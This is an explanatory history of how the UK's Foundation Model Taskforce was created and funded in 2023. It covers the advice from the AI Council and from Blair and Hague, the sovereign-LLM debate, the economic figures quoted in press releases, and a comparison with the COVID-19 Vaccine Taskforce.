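# Origins of the UK Foundation Model Taskforce, December 2022 to June 2023

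## What did the government announce in March and April 2023, and with how much money?

The Foundation Model Taskforce was a team of government and industry experts that the British government set up in 2023 to strengthen the country's position in the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Ministers announced it in March and gave it an initial £100 million in April. By September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce, the AI minister told Parliament (Camrose 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). In November it became the AI Safety Institute, which the technology secretary renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (Kyle 2025).

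### Foundation models and sovereign capability

A foundation model is an AI model that developers train on very large amounts of data and can adapt to many tasks. The same model may summarise a patient's notes and write computer code. A large language model is a foundation model that learns from text and can produce and analyse language. Other foundation models handle images, video or audio. All of them need a great deal of compute, which is the computing power used to train and run them.

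Few people outside the field had much reason to know these terms before the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google announced a rival, Bard, in February 2023. That month Rishi Sunak, Prime Minister since October 2022, created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which would later house the taskforce, from parts of two older departments and appointed Michelle Donelan to lead it.

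Ministers wanted "sovereign capability" from the taskforce, meaning a country's ability to build, run or securely obtain a technology without depending wholly on foreign firms. This could include a British-built rival to ChatGPT or, on a generous reading, a dependable contract with an American supplier, together with enough people in government who understood what they were buying. The official passages on the taskforce do not narrow the meaning further.

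The closest guide to the government's plans for foundation models is the "own, collaborate, access" approach from its 2021 Integrated Review of security and foreign policy. For any critical technology, Britain could lead the development itself (own), contribute to joint work with allies (collaborate), or obtain the technology from elsewhere through deals and relationships (access). The UK government's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* (2023), an update of that strategy, applied the approach to five priority technologies, including AI, and promised "a clear route to assured access" for each. Assured access is a weaker promise than ownership, and ministers did not specify which of the three routes they had in mind for foundation models.

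### March: a taskforce without a sum

The government first announced the taskforce in the Refresh, published on 13 March 2023. Most of the document concerns Russia, China, defence spending and similar subjects. The taskforce is covered in one paragraph, in the part on "strategic advantage". The government cited ChatGPT and Bard as signs of what foundation models could do, and promised to set up a joint government-industry body that would report to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State at DSIT. The body would have the power to advance sovereign capability in foundation models and would advise ministers directly.

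Ministers had decided to create the taskforce before deciding what it would do with that power, and they left it to propose its own mission. The government wrote that one of the taskforce's first priorities would be to "present a clear mission" for advancing Britain's AI capability and to put the options for action and investment in order. The government's paragraph on the taskforce gives no sum of money, names no chair and does not mention safety. The stated aims are capability and benefit to "our society and economy".

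The UK government's *Spring Budget 2023* (2023), published two days later, mentions the taskforce twice, once in the discussion of digital technologies and once in the list of policy decisions. Both entries shorten the paragraph in the Refresh, omitting the reporting line and the search for a mission. Neither includes a funding figure.

The costings table at the back of the Budget has no figure for it either. The table has 84 lines, including £235 million for potholes and £70 million for swimming pools. The only line for AI is £5 million in each of two years for a prize, which the government meant to award to researchers at £1 million a year for a decade. A project could still have had funding without a line, because the table covers decisions that directly changed public borrowing, and a department can pay for something out of an allocation it already holds. The Budget's biggest AI commitment,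 a supercomputer and research facility at about £900 million, has no line either.

The £900 million was for an exascale supercomputer, a machine able to do at least a billion billion calculations a second, and the AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power suited to AI and open to researchers. It was separate from the taskforce's money, though later announcements repeatedly mentioned the two together. An independent review of Britain's computing needs had recommended both projects the week before, after finding that the country's most powerful computer ranked 28th in the world. The UK government promised the money "subject to the usual business case processes", meaning that officials still had to make the detailed case for spending it. Asked in Parliament which department would pay, and when, the science minister Freeman (2023), in *ICT*, answered neither question and promised more information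 once those processes were over. The new Labour government shelved the exascale machine in August 2024 and revived the plan, at Edinburgh, in June 2025.

DSIT published its own account of the Budget on 16 March. *Government commits up to £3.5 billion to future of tech and science* covers the supercomputer, the prize, a ten-year quantum programme of £2.5 billion and £100 million for regional research projects. It does not mention the taskforce, although the taskforce was to be DSIT's own. The headline total does not include money for it either, since quantum, compute and the regional projects already add up to £3.5 billion.

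At the end of March the government published its white paper on AI regulation. DSIT had said in its Budget release that the approach would focus on the uses of AI and avoid rigid rules for products. In a written answer reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government described the approach as "context-based, proportionate and adaptable", with existing regulators dealing with AI in their own sectors and a central function scanning for new risks. A model that serves every sector is hard to fit into this scheme because no single regulator is responsible for it. The government announced the taskforce's funding separately, almost four weeks after the white paper.

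### The Cabinet discussion and the release of 24 April

The Cabinet discussed AI on Tuesday 18 April. McGrath (2023), in *GCHQ chief warns ministers at Cabinet meeting of AI risks*, reported that Sir Jeremy Fleming, the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, briefed ministers on AI's applications and risks. Downing Street gave few details beyond a mention of disinformation. Sunak told colleagues at the end of the discussion that AI could be one of the most important policies of the next few years because of its implications for the economy and national security. Reporters asked afterwards whether ministers had considered a threat to humanity's existence. The Prime Minister's spokesman replied that the government was "well aware of the potential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that could match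 people across most kinds of mental work, and that Donelan's department was leading on the issue.

McGrath also described the taskforce as modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, so the comparison was in circulation at least six days before DSIT made it official. It does not appear in the paragraph in the Refresh.

On Monday 24 April 2023, DSIT announced £100 million for the taskforce in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, a press release issued in the names of Sunak and Donelan. The release described the money as "initial start-up funding" and gave much more detail about the taskforce than ministers had in March.

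The taskforce now had more aims. It was still to build sovereign capability, though the word "sovereign" now appeared in inverted commas, and ministers' reason was that public services should benefit from the technology. It was also to make Britain "globally competitive" in foundation models and a world leader in applying them, and to encourage their adoption across the economy, with healthcare and teaching as the main examples. Finally, it was to work with the industry on making the models safe and reliable, so that Britain would act as a "global standard bearer for AI safety". In her own statement, Donelan linked adoption to safety. She said people and businesses would adopt AI if they trusted it, so the most valuable capability Britain could develop was in safety and reliability.

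The money was for "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement". The release did not specify the infrastructure and included no promise to train a British model. Procurement would mean, for example, a hospital trust or government department buying a service that runs on a foundation model, which would give a British firm an early contract. DSIT expected the first pilots in public services within six months, by late October.

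The release also gave the taskforce a nominal say in how the Budget's compute funding was spent. Ministers wanted it to play "a crucial role" in ensuring that the money went towards strengthening Britain in foundation models. The compute funding would be nine times the taskforce's own if the business cases were approved.

The taskforce would still report to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, as in the Refresh. An expert chair would follow "later in the summer"; the post went to the technology investor Ian Hogarth, as the UK government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. In the meantime, Matt Clifford, who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk research, would advise Sunak and Donelan on developing the taskforce, but the release did not make him acting chair.

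### The 7 per cent forecast

DSIT wrote that the technology was "predicted to raise global GDP by 7 percent over a decade", but named no source. The figure almost certainly comes from the bank Goldman Sachs, whose economists had published the same number four weeks earlier, on 26 March, in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, 2023).

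The bank was more guarded. It wrote that AI "could eventually" raise annual global GDP by 7 per cent, depending on how capable the technology proved to be and how quickly people adopted it. Its estimate assumed success, describing the economic potential of generative AI "if it delivers on its promise". The press release changed "could eventually" to "predicted to" and left out these conditions.

Goldman Sachs' later paper *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* starts from the finding that AI could ultimately automate about a quarter of work tasks in advanced economies, but forecasts no measurable effect on US GDP until 2027, with other countries following in later years. It puts the boost to growth by 2034 at 0.4 percentage points in the United States and an average of 0.3 points in other developed economies. Readers of the April release could easily have thought that the decade it referred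 to began in 2023.

DSIT also claimed in the release that broad adoption of such systems could triple national productivity growth, but it cited only "research" for this.

### The official already in charge

The taskforce had a head by 26 April, two days after the release. That afternoon, the AI Council (2023), an independent committee of researchers and executives that advised the government on AI, met online. According to its minutes, DSIT's Head of Digital Regulation, speaking "as Head of the new Foundation Model Taskforce", updated members on the taskforce and its £100 million. The minutes give the official's job title but not their name. Members offered their support and asked to stay involved.

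The chair ministers were seeking would therefore join a body that a civil servant was already running. The minutes do not show when the official started or how many staff there were. DSIT was under three months old and had to staff a new priority with the people it had, which may be why a regulation specialist was leading a programme for building national capability. That explanation is at least as likely as any policy motive.

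### Which £100 million, and was it new?

There were three separate sums of £100 million for technology that spring, two of them for AI. Paul Scully, a junior minister at DSIT, listed both AI sums in a written answer of 10 May, *Artificial Intelligence* (Scully, 2023). He gave £100 million for BridgeAI, a programme to spread AI in industries that had been slow to adopt it, and a separate £100 million for the taskforce. The third sum, for the Innovation Accelerators, the regional scheme in the Budget, is easy to confuse with these because one of the scheme's 26 projects was a hub in Manchester to connect businesses with AI research.

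| Sum | Purpose | When ministers announced it |
|---|---|---|
| About £900 million | Exascale supercomputer and AI Research Resource | Spring Budget, 15 March |
| £100 million | Innovation Accelerators: 26 research projects in Glasgow, Greater Manchester and the West Midlands | Spring Budget, 15 March |
| £100 million | BridgeAI, for sectors such as construction | March |
| £100 million, "initial" | Foundation Model Taskforce | 24 April |

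The government thus announced the taskforce's £100 million on 24 April, and accounts that place it in the Refresh or the Budget are wrong. Whether it was new money is harder to establish. DSIT described it as coming "on top of" the £900 million, which shows only that it was separate from the compute funding. The Treasury might have added to DSIT's budget, or DSIT might have found the sum in its existing budget.

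On 10 May, Scully called the £100 million "initial funding" and said it was for building capability in foundation models, securing that capability for key uses, and leading on safety and reliability. Two weeks later, answering a question about large language models, Scully (2023) repeated much of the April release in *Artificial Intelligence*. He added that the taskforce would invest in opportunities "to support the development of models", and that its projects were likely to concentrate on public services, including healthcare, and on national security. This came slightly closer than the April release to saying that the taskforce would build models. He did not mention on either occasion where the money came from or how many years it had to last.

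In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the November 2023 paper that turned the taskforce into a permanent institute, ministers promised to continue "the Taskforce's 2024 to 2025 funding" as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. The taskforce therefore had money for a second financial year, but the paper does not specify how much, or whether it was part of the original £100 million or additional to it.

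## Who had argued for a national effort on foundation models?

In the three months before ministers announced the taskforce, the AI Council, two former party leaders, a BT executive and a senior computer scientist called for a national effort on foundation models. They agreed that Britain should not depend wholly on foreign companies for the technology. They were much less clear about what Britain should build, and none said how much it would cost.

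### The AI Council's memo, December 2022

In *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022), a three-page draft memo from the month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the AI Council urged the government to build "national and sovereign capability" in large language models. It warned that Britain otherwise risked "handing the keys to a strategically significant technology to overseas companies".

The Council thought Britain was already behind because large language models needed money, computers and skilled people in one place, whereas other AI methods did well when many small teams worked on them. American and Chinese technology companies had all three. British start-ups could not raise the long-term capital available in the United States, and British academics did not have the computing power. The Council wrote that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, lacked the abilities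 of the best systems and would improve more slowly, so it did not expect them to close the gap.

On security, the Council wrote that hostile states were "likely" already using the models to spread disinformation and to draw British and allied personnel into conversation in chat rooms, though it cited no evidence for this. Within two to five years, it wrote, models might find flaws in software and write code to exploit them in real time, or search the entire web to identify undercover agents. It argued that a country with a leading model of its own would be better able to defend itself.

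The Council wanted the public sector to become an early customer for existing models, which could tutor pupils, pull together a patient's records for a doctor or help people find their way around government services. It also wanted the contracts to build up an industry, with the government developing these programmes alongside "British founded, headquartered and owned applied AI specialist companies". Ministers never went that far in public. In April they hoped only to create opportunities for "domestic innovation".

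The Council formally asked the government to "join up with industry and academia", examine the options for a national capability, set out the risks of doing nothing and write "a clear plan of action". It did not ask for money or a new body. Members plainly had a British model in mind, since elsewhere in the memo they described investment in "a national and sovereign LLM" as a way to make the country less vulnerable, but they left the decision about building one to the plan.

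### Two calls on one day

On 22 February 2023 Tony Blair, the former Labour Prime Minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, published *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) through Blair's institute. The report set out a long programme that included AI alongside subjects ranging from pension funds to planning law. It went further than the AI Council, calling for "government-led development of sovereign general-purpose AI systems" to support a large share of public services.

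Blair and Hague proposed that the government buy systems from a consortium of British AI firms, which had the expertise, and meanwhile set up an elite public laboratory modelled on OpenAI and DeepMind, the London company that Google had bought in 2014. The laboratory would ensure that the state owned some of the technology and employed people who understood it. They also wanted to reserve part of a new public supercomputing resource for training sovereign language models. Departments would bid for time on the machines, and a board of experts convened by Downing Street and the Cabinet Office would choose between the bids. Blair and Hague thought there might be "only a few months" in which policy could still help British firms catch up.

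Their chapter on AI infrastructure contains no cost estimates for any of this, although they noted that leading companies were spending billions of dollars on such systems.

Blair and Hague's best-known evidence of weakness was that Britain had only 1.3 per cent of the combined computing power of the world's top 500 supercomputers, less than Italy or Finland. That figure is a fair measure of how poorly the country had equipped its researchers, but a worse guide to British AI as a whole, because it largely misses the private data centres where companies train their models. Blair and Hague also wrote that Britain was the only leading nation whose output of AI papers had fallen in the previous year, that researchers were leaving universities for American companies, and that promising firms kept selling to foreign buyers. Germany's BioNTech had just agreed to buy InstaDeep, an AI company that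 had moved to London from Tunisia, for £562 million.

MPs heard a similar case the same morning from Adrian Joseph, BT's chief data and AI officer and a member of the AI Council. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he told them that Britain was in an "arms race" with American and Chinese technology companies, and that the Council had written to the government and "strongly suggested that the UK should have a national ...". He said Britain still ranked third in the world in AI, but he feared it would miss out on large language models and hand over control to companies that already had the cloud computing and the expertise.

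The press called this "BritGPT". Tech Monitor reported that day that Joseph wanted Britain to develop its own large language model, and a later article credited him with calling for a "BritGPT". Joseph did not use that word or specify a single national model, and "a national investment" could equally have meant support for several companies.

Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton and another member of the Council, was more explicit. She told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that Britain was not going to compete with Google and Microsoft, but that it "absolutely" needed a sovereign large language model capability. Three hundred people were meeting that day at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and supporters had already pitched the idea to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). She wanted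 the government's backing more than its cash, because "the money is out there".

Hall's main example was the health service. She argued that ChatGPT made mistakes because its developers had trained it on the whole internet, whereas a model trained on NHS data would learn from records that people could trust. She also argued that Britain should not rely on foreign technology for something so valuable. This second argument is stronger than the one about accuracy. Good records would help, but language models also invent things, and Jen Gennai of Google had told the same hearing that her company was still working on that problem.

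### Compute, and the Council's second attempt

Sir Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist who gave evidence beside Hall, worried most about university researchers, who had no dependable access to the compute they needed. The Future of Compute Review, the source of the Budget's supercomputing plans, addressed this problem. Sunak had commissioned it as chancellor, and the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani led it. Before it was published, Blair and Hague had urged ministers to implement it "in full". The review argued for computing power across British science, and that argument did not depend on Britain building its own ChatGPT.

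The AI Council returned to the subject in April, when the taskforce had been announced but was not yet running. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, led a small group of members that included Hall and Marc Warner, the chief executive of the AI company Faculty. They had spent March consulting researchers, companies and civil society. The AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023) offered the group's work to "refine the scope and focus" of the taskforce and listed seven functions for a national capability.

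| Function | What the AI Council wanted |
|---|---|
| Scrutinise | Rigorous testing of what models can and cannot do |
| Steward | Standards and good practice for responsible development |
| Grow | Stronger British companies, partly through public procurement |
| Promote | Responsible adoption where society needs it, with the public sector as an early customer |
| Innovate | Shared infrastructure for open research |
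| Collaborate | Joint work with other countries |
| Secure | Access to the AI that national security requires, and defences against new threats |

Most of the list develops the December memo, but the Council now wrote of "national capability" instead of "national and sovereign capability", and it put testing first. In an annex it proposed an "AI proving ground", based on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which the United States founded in 1915 because it feared losing its early lead in flight to Europe. The committee's engineers and pilots tested each new aircraft before deployment, worked with manufacturers on faults that appeared in use and set the first national standards for how aircraft should handle, but they did not build the aircraft. A British proving ground would likewise test models that private companies had built, and its researchers would help to solve problems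 that arose when public bodies used them.

An organisation like that could be useful to a country with no leading model of its own, and would cost far less than trying to build one.

### The case against a British model

Cost was the obvious objection, and the advocates had given very few figures that critics could check. The closest to a price was in a footnote in the April briefing, where the AI Council cited estimates of $5 million to $12 million for training GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. Blair and Hague's "billions of dollars" referred to the leading companies' spending on their whole effort. The taskforce's £100 million would have covered the estimated cost of training GPT-3 several times over, but it was a small fraction of what those companies were spending. Whether Britain could afford its own model therefore depended on how good the model had to be and how long it had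 to remain so.

In February 2024, a House of Lords committee recommended exploring a sovereign capability, but cautiously suggested that commissioning outside developers "might work best". Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford machine-learning specialist and a member of the Lords, took the ambition to mean building a rival to the best American systems. He told the Lords in late 2024 that competing with American companies to train models on the scale of GPT-4 or Gemini would be "pointless, because of the prohibitive costs", as reported in The Stack's *House of Lords homegrown "sovereign" British LLM plan slammed as "pointless"*.

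Tarassenko wanted the government to back British companies that used medium-sized models and their own data, and to give them privileged access to public datasets. His position was closer to what Hall had told MPs than the word "sovereign" suggests. She too had ruled out competing with Google, and her best example was a model for NHS data.

A second objection was that a state-backed model would duplicate what companies already sold. Hugh Milward of Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, made a related point at the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's February hearing. He supported British AI development, but said that if Britain regulated how people used AI, it could "worry less about where it is developed".

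The advocates replied that buying a service leaves the seller in control. Michael Wooldridge, who directed foundational AI research at the Turing Institute, told Tech Monitor that researchers and public bodies often had to sign non-disclosure agreements to use the big companies' models. He thought it "utterly unacceptable" for government organisations to feed sensitive data to those companies' algorithms.

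This answers only part of the objection. A hospital can keep its records private by running someone else's model on its own computers, so privacy alone does not require Britain to train its own. The risk of losing access is a better argument, because a foreign supplier could raise its prices, withdraw the service or obey a foreign government. But a model that Britain has downloaded and can run itself offers some protection against that. In 2022 the AI Council thought open models were too weak to matter much, but by late 2024, according to The Stack, American government agencies including the State Department were using Meta's open models.

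People still disagree about whether Britain should train its own foundation models. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister and former Meta executive, said in City AM's *UK is of 'marginal relevance'* that "no one in their right mind" would train one there. According to The Next Web's *Britain's Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE*, the British start-up Cosine plans to train a model called Lumen Sovereign entirely on a supercomputer in Bristol, using compute from a £500 million government programme. BT is one of the companies backing the project, which addresses the concern Joseph had raised. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) takes a position between the two, recommending that Britain have enough computing capacity to run AI for critical uses but not try to out-build the United States or China.

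### Did any of this influence ministers?

The AI Council's advice reached the government. The surviving memo is a draft, but in April the Council referred to a "ministerial briefing" of December 2022 that had made the same recommendation, and Joseph had told MPs of a letter. The Council had asked government and industry to work out a plan together, which was much the task ministers set in the March Refresh. The similarity may reflect the memo's influence, but governments often respond to an unfamiliar technology by asking experts for a plan, and no minister or official is on record as crediting the memo.

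Blair and Hague's report appeared 19 days before the Refresh. That left very little time for a new idea to get into a national security strategy, although officials can add a paragraph late. Ministers were at least as likely to have been considering the taskforce already.

All three documents use the word "sovereign", but this is weak evidence of influence because defence officials had used it for years. They also use different names for the technology. The Council refers to large language models, Blair and Hague to general-purpose AI systems, and the government to foundation models. The April release has a closer resemblance to Blair and Hague's proposals because it includes plans for procurement and compute, and they had asked for both. Blair and Hague had also praised the Vaccine Taskforce as a way to run government programmes. Ministers did not take up their proposal for a public laboratory.

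The UK government also quoted Warner, who had helped to lead the Council's work that spring, in the April release. He welcomed the funding and said it would help to "protect national security". His inclusion shows that the department was in touch with its advisers. Warner's company sold AI services and Joseph worked for BT, so both had business interests in the field, though this does not establish why either man gave the advice he did.

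Blair and Hague quoted a remark about "infinite AI interns for everybody" by Matt Clifford, who advised on setting up the taskforce. This is weak evidence that he was involved in their report, because they took the quotation from a magazine article and did not list him among the report's reviewers. His position at ARIA is more relevant. He chaired the agency when Hall said supporters had pitched to it, and the AI Council had planned a roundtable with it for January 2023.

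*Matt Clifford*, a profile by Clarke (2025) for the Observer, traced Clifford's involvement further back, to the summer of 2022, when an OpenAI board member showed him a demonstration of ChatGPT. Clifford then arranged a meeting between Sunak, soon to become Prime Minister, and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Several unnamed sources told Clarke that Sunak did not immediately grasp what he had seen. After ChatGPT's release, she wrote, the government "leaned on" Clifford. If this account is right, Sunak had someone to advise him on the subject before the Council wrote its memo.

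The closest link between the February report and the government is Nitarshan Rajkumar, evidently one of the report's co-authors, though neither the report nor the release names him prominently. James Phillips, a former science adviser to Boris Johnson and himself a co-author, included "@Nitarshan" when he listed the others in *S&T*. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that when Rajkumar left in August 2024, he had spent two years advising the technology department and its predecessor, which would mean he was already in government when the report came out. He was senior policy adviser to the technology secretary and helped to create the supercomputing programme, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. When he left, Clifford said that few people deserved more credit for Britain's progress in "state capacity in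 AI" over the previous 18 months, a period that began at about the time of the report.

So someone who had worked on the call for sovereign AI was also advising the department that would run the taskforce. He could have brought ideas from the report into government, or from government into the report. There is no evidence that he drafted the paragraph in the Refresh.

### Where "triple" came from

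DSIT's unsourced line about tripling productivity growth in the April release may have come from the February report. Blair and Hague had written there that "widespread adoption of AI tools in R&D could triple productivity-growth rates", citing a paper by economists at MIT and the University of California, Los Angeles.

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, studied 151 deep-learning models, mostly to find out how much progress in AI research depended on computing power and how much on skilled people. Their evidence came from two computer-vision tasks and did not concern chatbots. They found that research of this kind relied far more on capital, meaning equipment such as computers, than ordinary American science and engineering did. They then put the result into a standard model of economic growth, in which new ideas accumulate in the long run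 at the rate

g = n(β + γ) / (1 − β − θ)

Here n is population growth, and β, γ and θ measure how strongly the output of ideas responds to capital, to researchers and to the existing stock of ideas. A higher β raises the top of the fraction and lowers the bottom, so growth speeds up. Better-equipped scientists produce more ideas, which makes the economy grow faster, and a richer economy can buy its scientists still more equipment.

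Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that if deep learning spread throughout American research, productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its average over the previous 70 years. They reached "2- to 3-fold" only by comparing the result with the last decade, when growth was only 0.8 per cent a year. Blair and Hague cited the top of the higher range without mentioning the slow decade or that the estimate was for the United States. By April the claim was about the adoption of foundation models across a whole economy, with no mention of research and development.

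The same unusual figure appears in both the February report and the April release. It is reasonable to infer that somebody who worked on the release knew the report or the paper behind it, but this doesn't show who persuaded ministers to create the taskforce in March.

### What Sunak had decided

First-hand accounts add little on that point. In Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA*, Phillips described how he had helped to set up ARIA and push for rapid COVID testing under Johnson, but he did not discuss the AI taskforce. After the £100 million announcement, Tech Monitor asked Sunak whether some of the new resources would go towards a "BritGPT". He did not commit to this, saying the government was "trying to figure out what the right thing for us to do is". He said building foundation models was one possibility, along with research and access to talented people, and that he would wait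 for the taskforce's advice.

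## What was taken from the Vaccine Taskforce?

The Vaccine Taskforce ordered COVID-19 vaccines for Britain in 2020, before anyone knew which of them would work. Like the Vaccine Taskforce, the AI taskforce had a chair from outside government who reported directly to the Prime Minister, and ministers later promised it the same delegated authority. But the AI taskforce started with about a fiftieth of the money and had to work out its own mission.

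### How the Vaccine Taskforce worked

Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, proposed the Vaccine Taskforce because he thought officials lacked the skills to develop and buy unproven vaccines. The government set it up inside the business department in April 2020. In May, Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, appointed the biotech investor Kate Bingham to chair it, a job she did unpaid until December, according to Oxford University's *Another war is coming…*. In her 2021 lecture, *From Wartime to Peacetime*, Bingham said she had "deliberately sought and obtained a personal mandate" from Johnson when she took the job.

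She reported directly to him and was not accountable to the business or health departments, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). A separate "senior responsible owner" answered to the business department for the Vaccine Taskforce's performance. By December 2020 the taskforce had the equivalent of 202 full-time staff, of whom 80 came from outside the civil service. The outsiders knew the science and the companies, while officials handled most of the negotiation and project management.

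About 190 possible vaccines were in development worldwide. The business department first ruled out those that could not start clinical trials in 2020, which left about 50. It cut these to 23 based on the likely immune response and whether the company could deliver, then began detailed checks on 12.

Officials expected most of them to fail. In the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*, the estimated chance of any one vaccine proving safe and effective was between 5 and 10 per cent. If each vaccine has a chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n vaccines works is

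1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the seven vaccines that Britain eventually chose, this comes to between 30 and 52 per cent, and for the 12 it originally planned to buy, between 46 and 72 per cent. The formula assumes that each vaccine succeeds or fails independently, but two vaccines based on the same new technology might well fail for the same reason. The Vaccine Taskforce therefore spread its orders across four types of vaccine.

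Public bodies normally buy a vaccine after the regulator has approved it. The Vaccine Taskforce instead made advance purchase commitments, which are promises to buy a product still in development, often with some of the money paid up front. The National Audit Office found that the first five contracts included £914 million in upfront payments, which helped companies run trials and start manufacturing. The money counted towards the price if the vaccine was approved. If the vaccine failed, only one contract guaranteed a full refund, and two offered no refund.

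Ministers also had to approve these deals quickly. The business department's investment committee usually took four weeks to consider a large proposal, but took seven to nine days for those from the Vaccine Taskforce. Anything above £150 million then went to a single panel of four ministers, from the business and health departments, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, while smaller sums went to a panel of senior officials. The Treasury raised the department's spending limit from £70 million to £150 million only in September 2020, after Britain had agreed outline terms for five of the seven vaccines. The higher limit therefore cannot explain the earliest deals, for which Johnson's backing was probably more important.

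By 8 December 2020, when the NHS gave its first vaccination, Britain had contracts with five suppliers for 267 million doses, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. By the end of October 2021 it had contracts or agreements with six suppliers for more than 340 million, according to the National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022). The Vaccine Taskforce had by then spent £3.3 billion of the £4.6 billion available to March 2022. British regulators eventually approved all seven of the original vaccines, though the NHS had used only four of them by September 2022.

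### From emergency unit to model of government

On the government's side, Bingham credited the Prime Minister's authority, a strong team of officials under director general Nick Elliott, and the panel of ministers, an idea she said came from "the venture capital playbook". The ministers accepted large risks because the vaccines cost very little compared with another lockdown.

She wanted government to keep working this way in "peacetime", with more scientists in the civil service and more reward for results than for following procedure. The idea was already familiar when ConservativeHome's *The best civil service in the world* (2022) opened with the view that there must be lessons in her success.

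In February 2023, Blair and Hague cited the Vaccine Taskforce in their case for rebuilding the state. They called it the greatest success of Britain's pandemic response and wrote that it "was made possible by exempting it from normal government processes". They complained that no significant reform had followed.

They wanted to appoint experts as "executive ministers", who would run programmes themselves and answer to Parliament without the usual appointment to the House of Lords. They wanted fewer "veto points", the stages at which somebody in Whitehall can stop a project. Research programmes would face much lighter Treasury business cases, and expert reviewers would judge the results instead of generalist auditors. A new Advanced Procurement Agency would buy risky products early and test them, for example in a single hospital trust, accepting that some would fail.

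"Exempting" overstates what happened in 2020. Officials still had to write a full business case for each investment, and the UK government said the Vaccine Taskforce was formally accountable through "the usual Civil Service procedures". Bingham stressed that only ministers committed public money. She was an adviser with exceptional access to the Prime Minister, but she lacked the formal powers of an executive minister.

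Still, one of Bingham's stories supports Blair and Hague. The Vaccine Taskforce had introduced a British partner to a North American company that could make vaccines from plants in six weeks, and the two had agreed outline terms. Officials then insisted on normal procurement rules and asked for what Bingham called "literally thousands of forms", and the deal collapsed. On this evidence, faster approvals clearly helped, but the case for removing approvals altogether is weaker.

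### What the two taskforces had in common

The AI taskforce had its direct reporting line from the start, but the UK government didn't compare it with the Vaccine Taskforce until April. The government then described it as "modelled on the success of" its predecessor, without specifying which features it meant. Ministers may have been copying the Vaccine Taskforce all along, or may have noticed the resemblance later and found it useful. In June the government was a little more specific, promising "the same agility and delegated authority".

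| Feature | Vaccine Taskforce | Foundation Model Taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Chair reported to the Prime Minister | Reported to the Prime Minister and technology secretary |
| Outside chair | Biotech investor, appointed about a month after the unit began | Technology investor, appointed three months after the first announcement |
| Delegated authority | Higher spending limits and a panel of ministers | Promised in June 2023, without stated limits |
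| Hiring | 80 of 202 staff from outside the civil service after eight months | 23 technical researchers by February 2024 |
| First budget | £5.2 billion | £100 million |
| Goal | Vaccinate the population as soon as practicable | Propose a mission for advancing British AI capability |

The Vaccine Taskforce's first business case was worth 52 times the AI taskforce's initial funding. By December 2020 its expected budget had risen to £6.2 billion, 62 times that funding. Most of the budget was for vaccines and factories, but running costs up to 2022–23 came to £91 million, nearly as much as the AI taskforce's entire initial funding.

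This made the most distinctive part of the Vaccine Taskforce's design much less relevant. That part was a special panel of ministers to consider investments above £150 million, and the AI taskforce could not have made an investment that large. It had a greater need for freedom over hiring and pay.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The Vaccine Taskforce had to obtain enough doses of a working vaccine as soon as possible. This was difficult, but the goal was clear and anyone could count the doses. Clinical trials and a regulator determined which vaccines were safe and effective, and the companies making them wanted to sell.

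Unlike vaccines, foundation models in 2023 did not need a British regulator's approval before release, and no trial could establish whether the country had acquired "capability". In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* (2026), Coleman and Lawrence put clear, measurable aims first among the reasons for the Vaccine Taskforce's success, but the AI taskforce first had to decide what its aims were.

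A portfolio was also harder to build. Buying several vaccines made sense because the government could afford for most of them to fail, but the AI taskforce did not have the money to fund several attempts at building models as good as those of the leading companies.

The comparison works better for Britain's weak position as a customer. Bingham knew that Britain could not outbid the United States or the European Union for vaccines, so she tried to make it the "best global client". It offered early money, help with manufacturing, a quick regulator and a register of trial volunteers that more than 500,000 people joined. A government dealing with American AI companies also needed to offer them something besides its size. By June 2023 the companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models for research and safety work. That promise was useful, but the Vaccine Taskforce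 had contracts for supply.

The Vaccine Taskforce had a third objective, to build up vaccine manufacturing in Britain for this pandemic and later ones, which was its closest equivalent to sovereign capability. Its record on manufacturing was mixed. It paid for new equipment at Oxford Biomedica, which produced an estimated 76 million doses of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine. But it also spent £127 million on a plant in Braintree that was not needed for COVID-19 vaccines. The government put at least £141 million into a manufacturing centre in Oxfordshire, whose board decided to sell it to the American company Catalent in April 2022.

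Some of that spending was insurance, since Britain would have needed spare factories if foreign supplies had failed. But Britain got much of its vaccine through early contracts with foreign companies, so the Vaccine Taskforce is a better precedent for securing access to AI than for training a British model.

### Criticism of the Vaccine Taskforce itself

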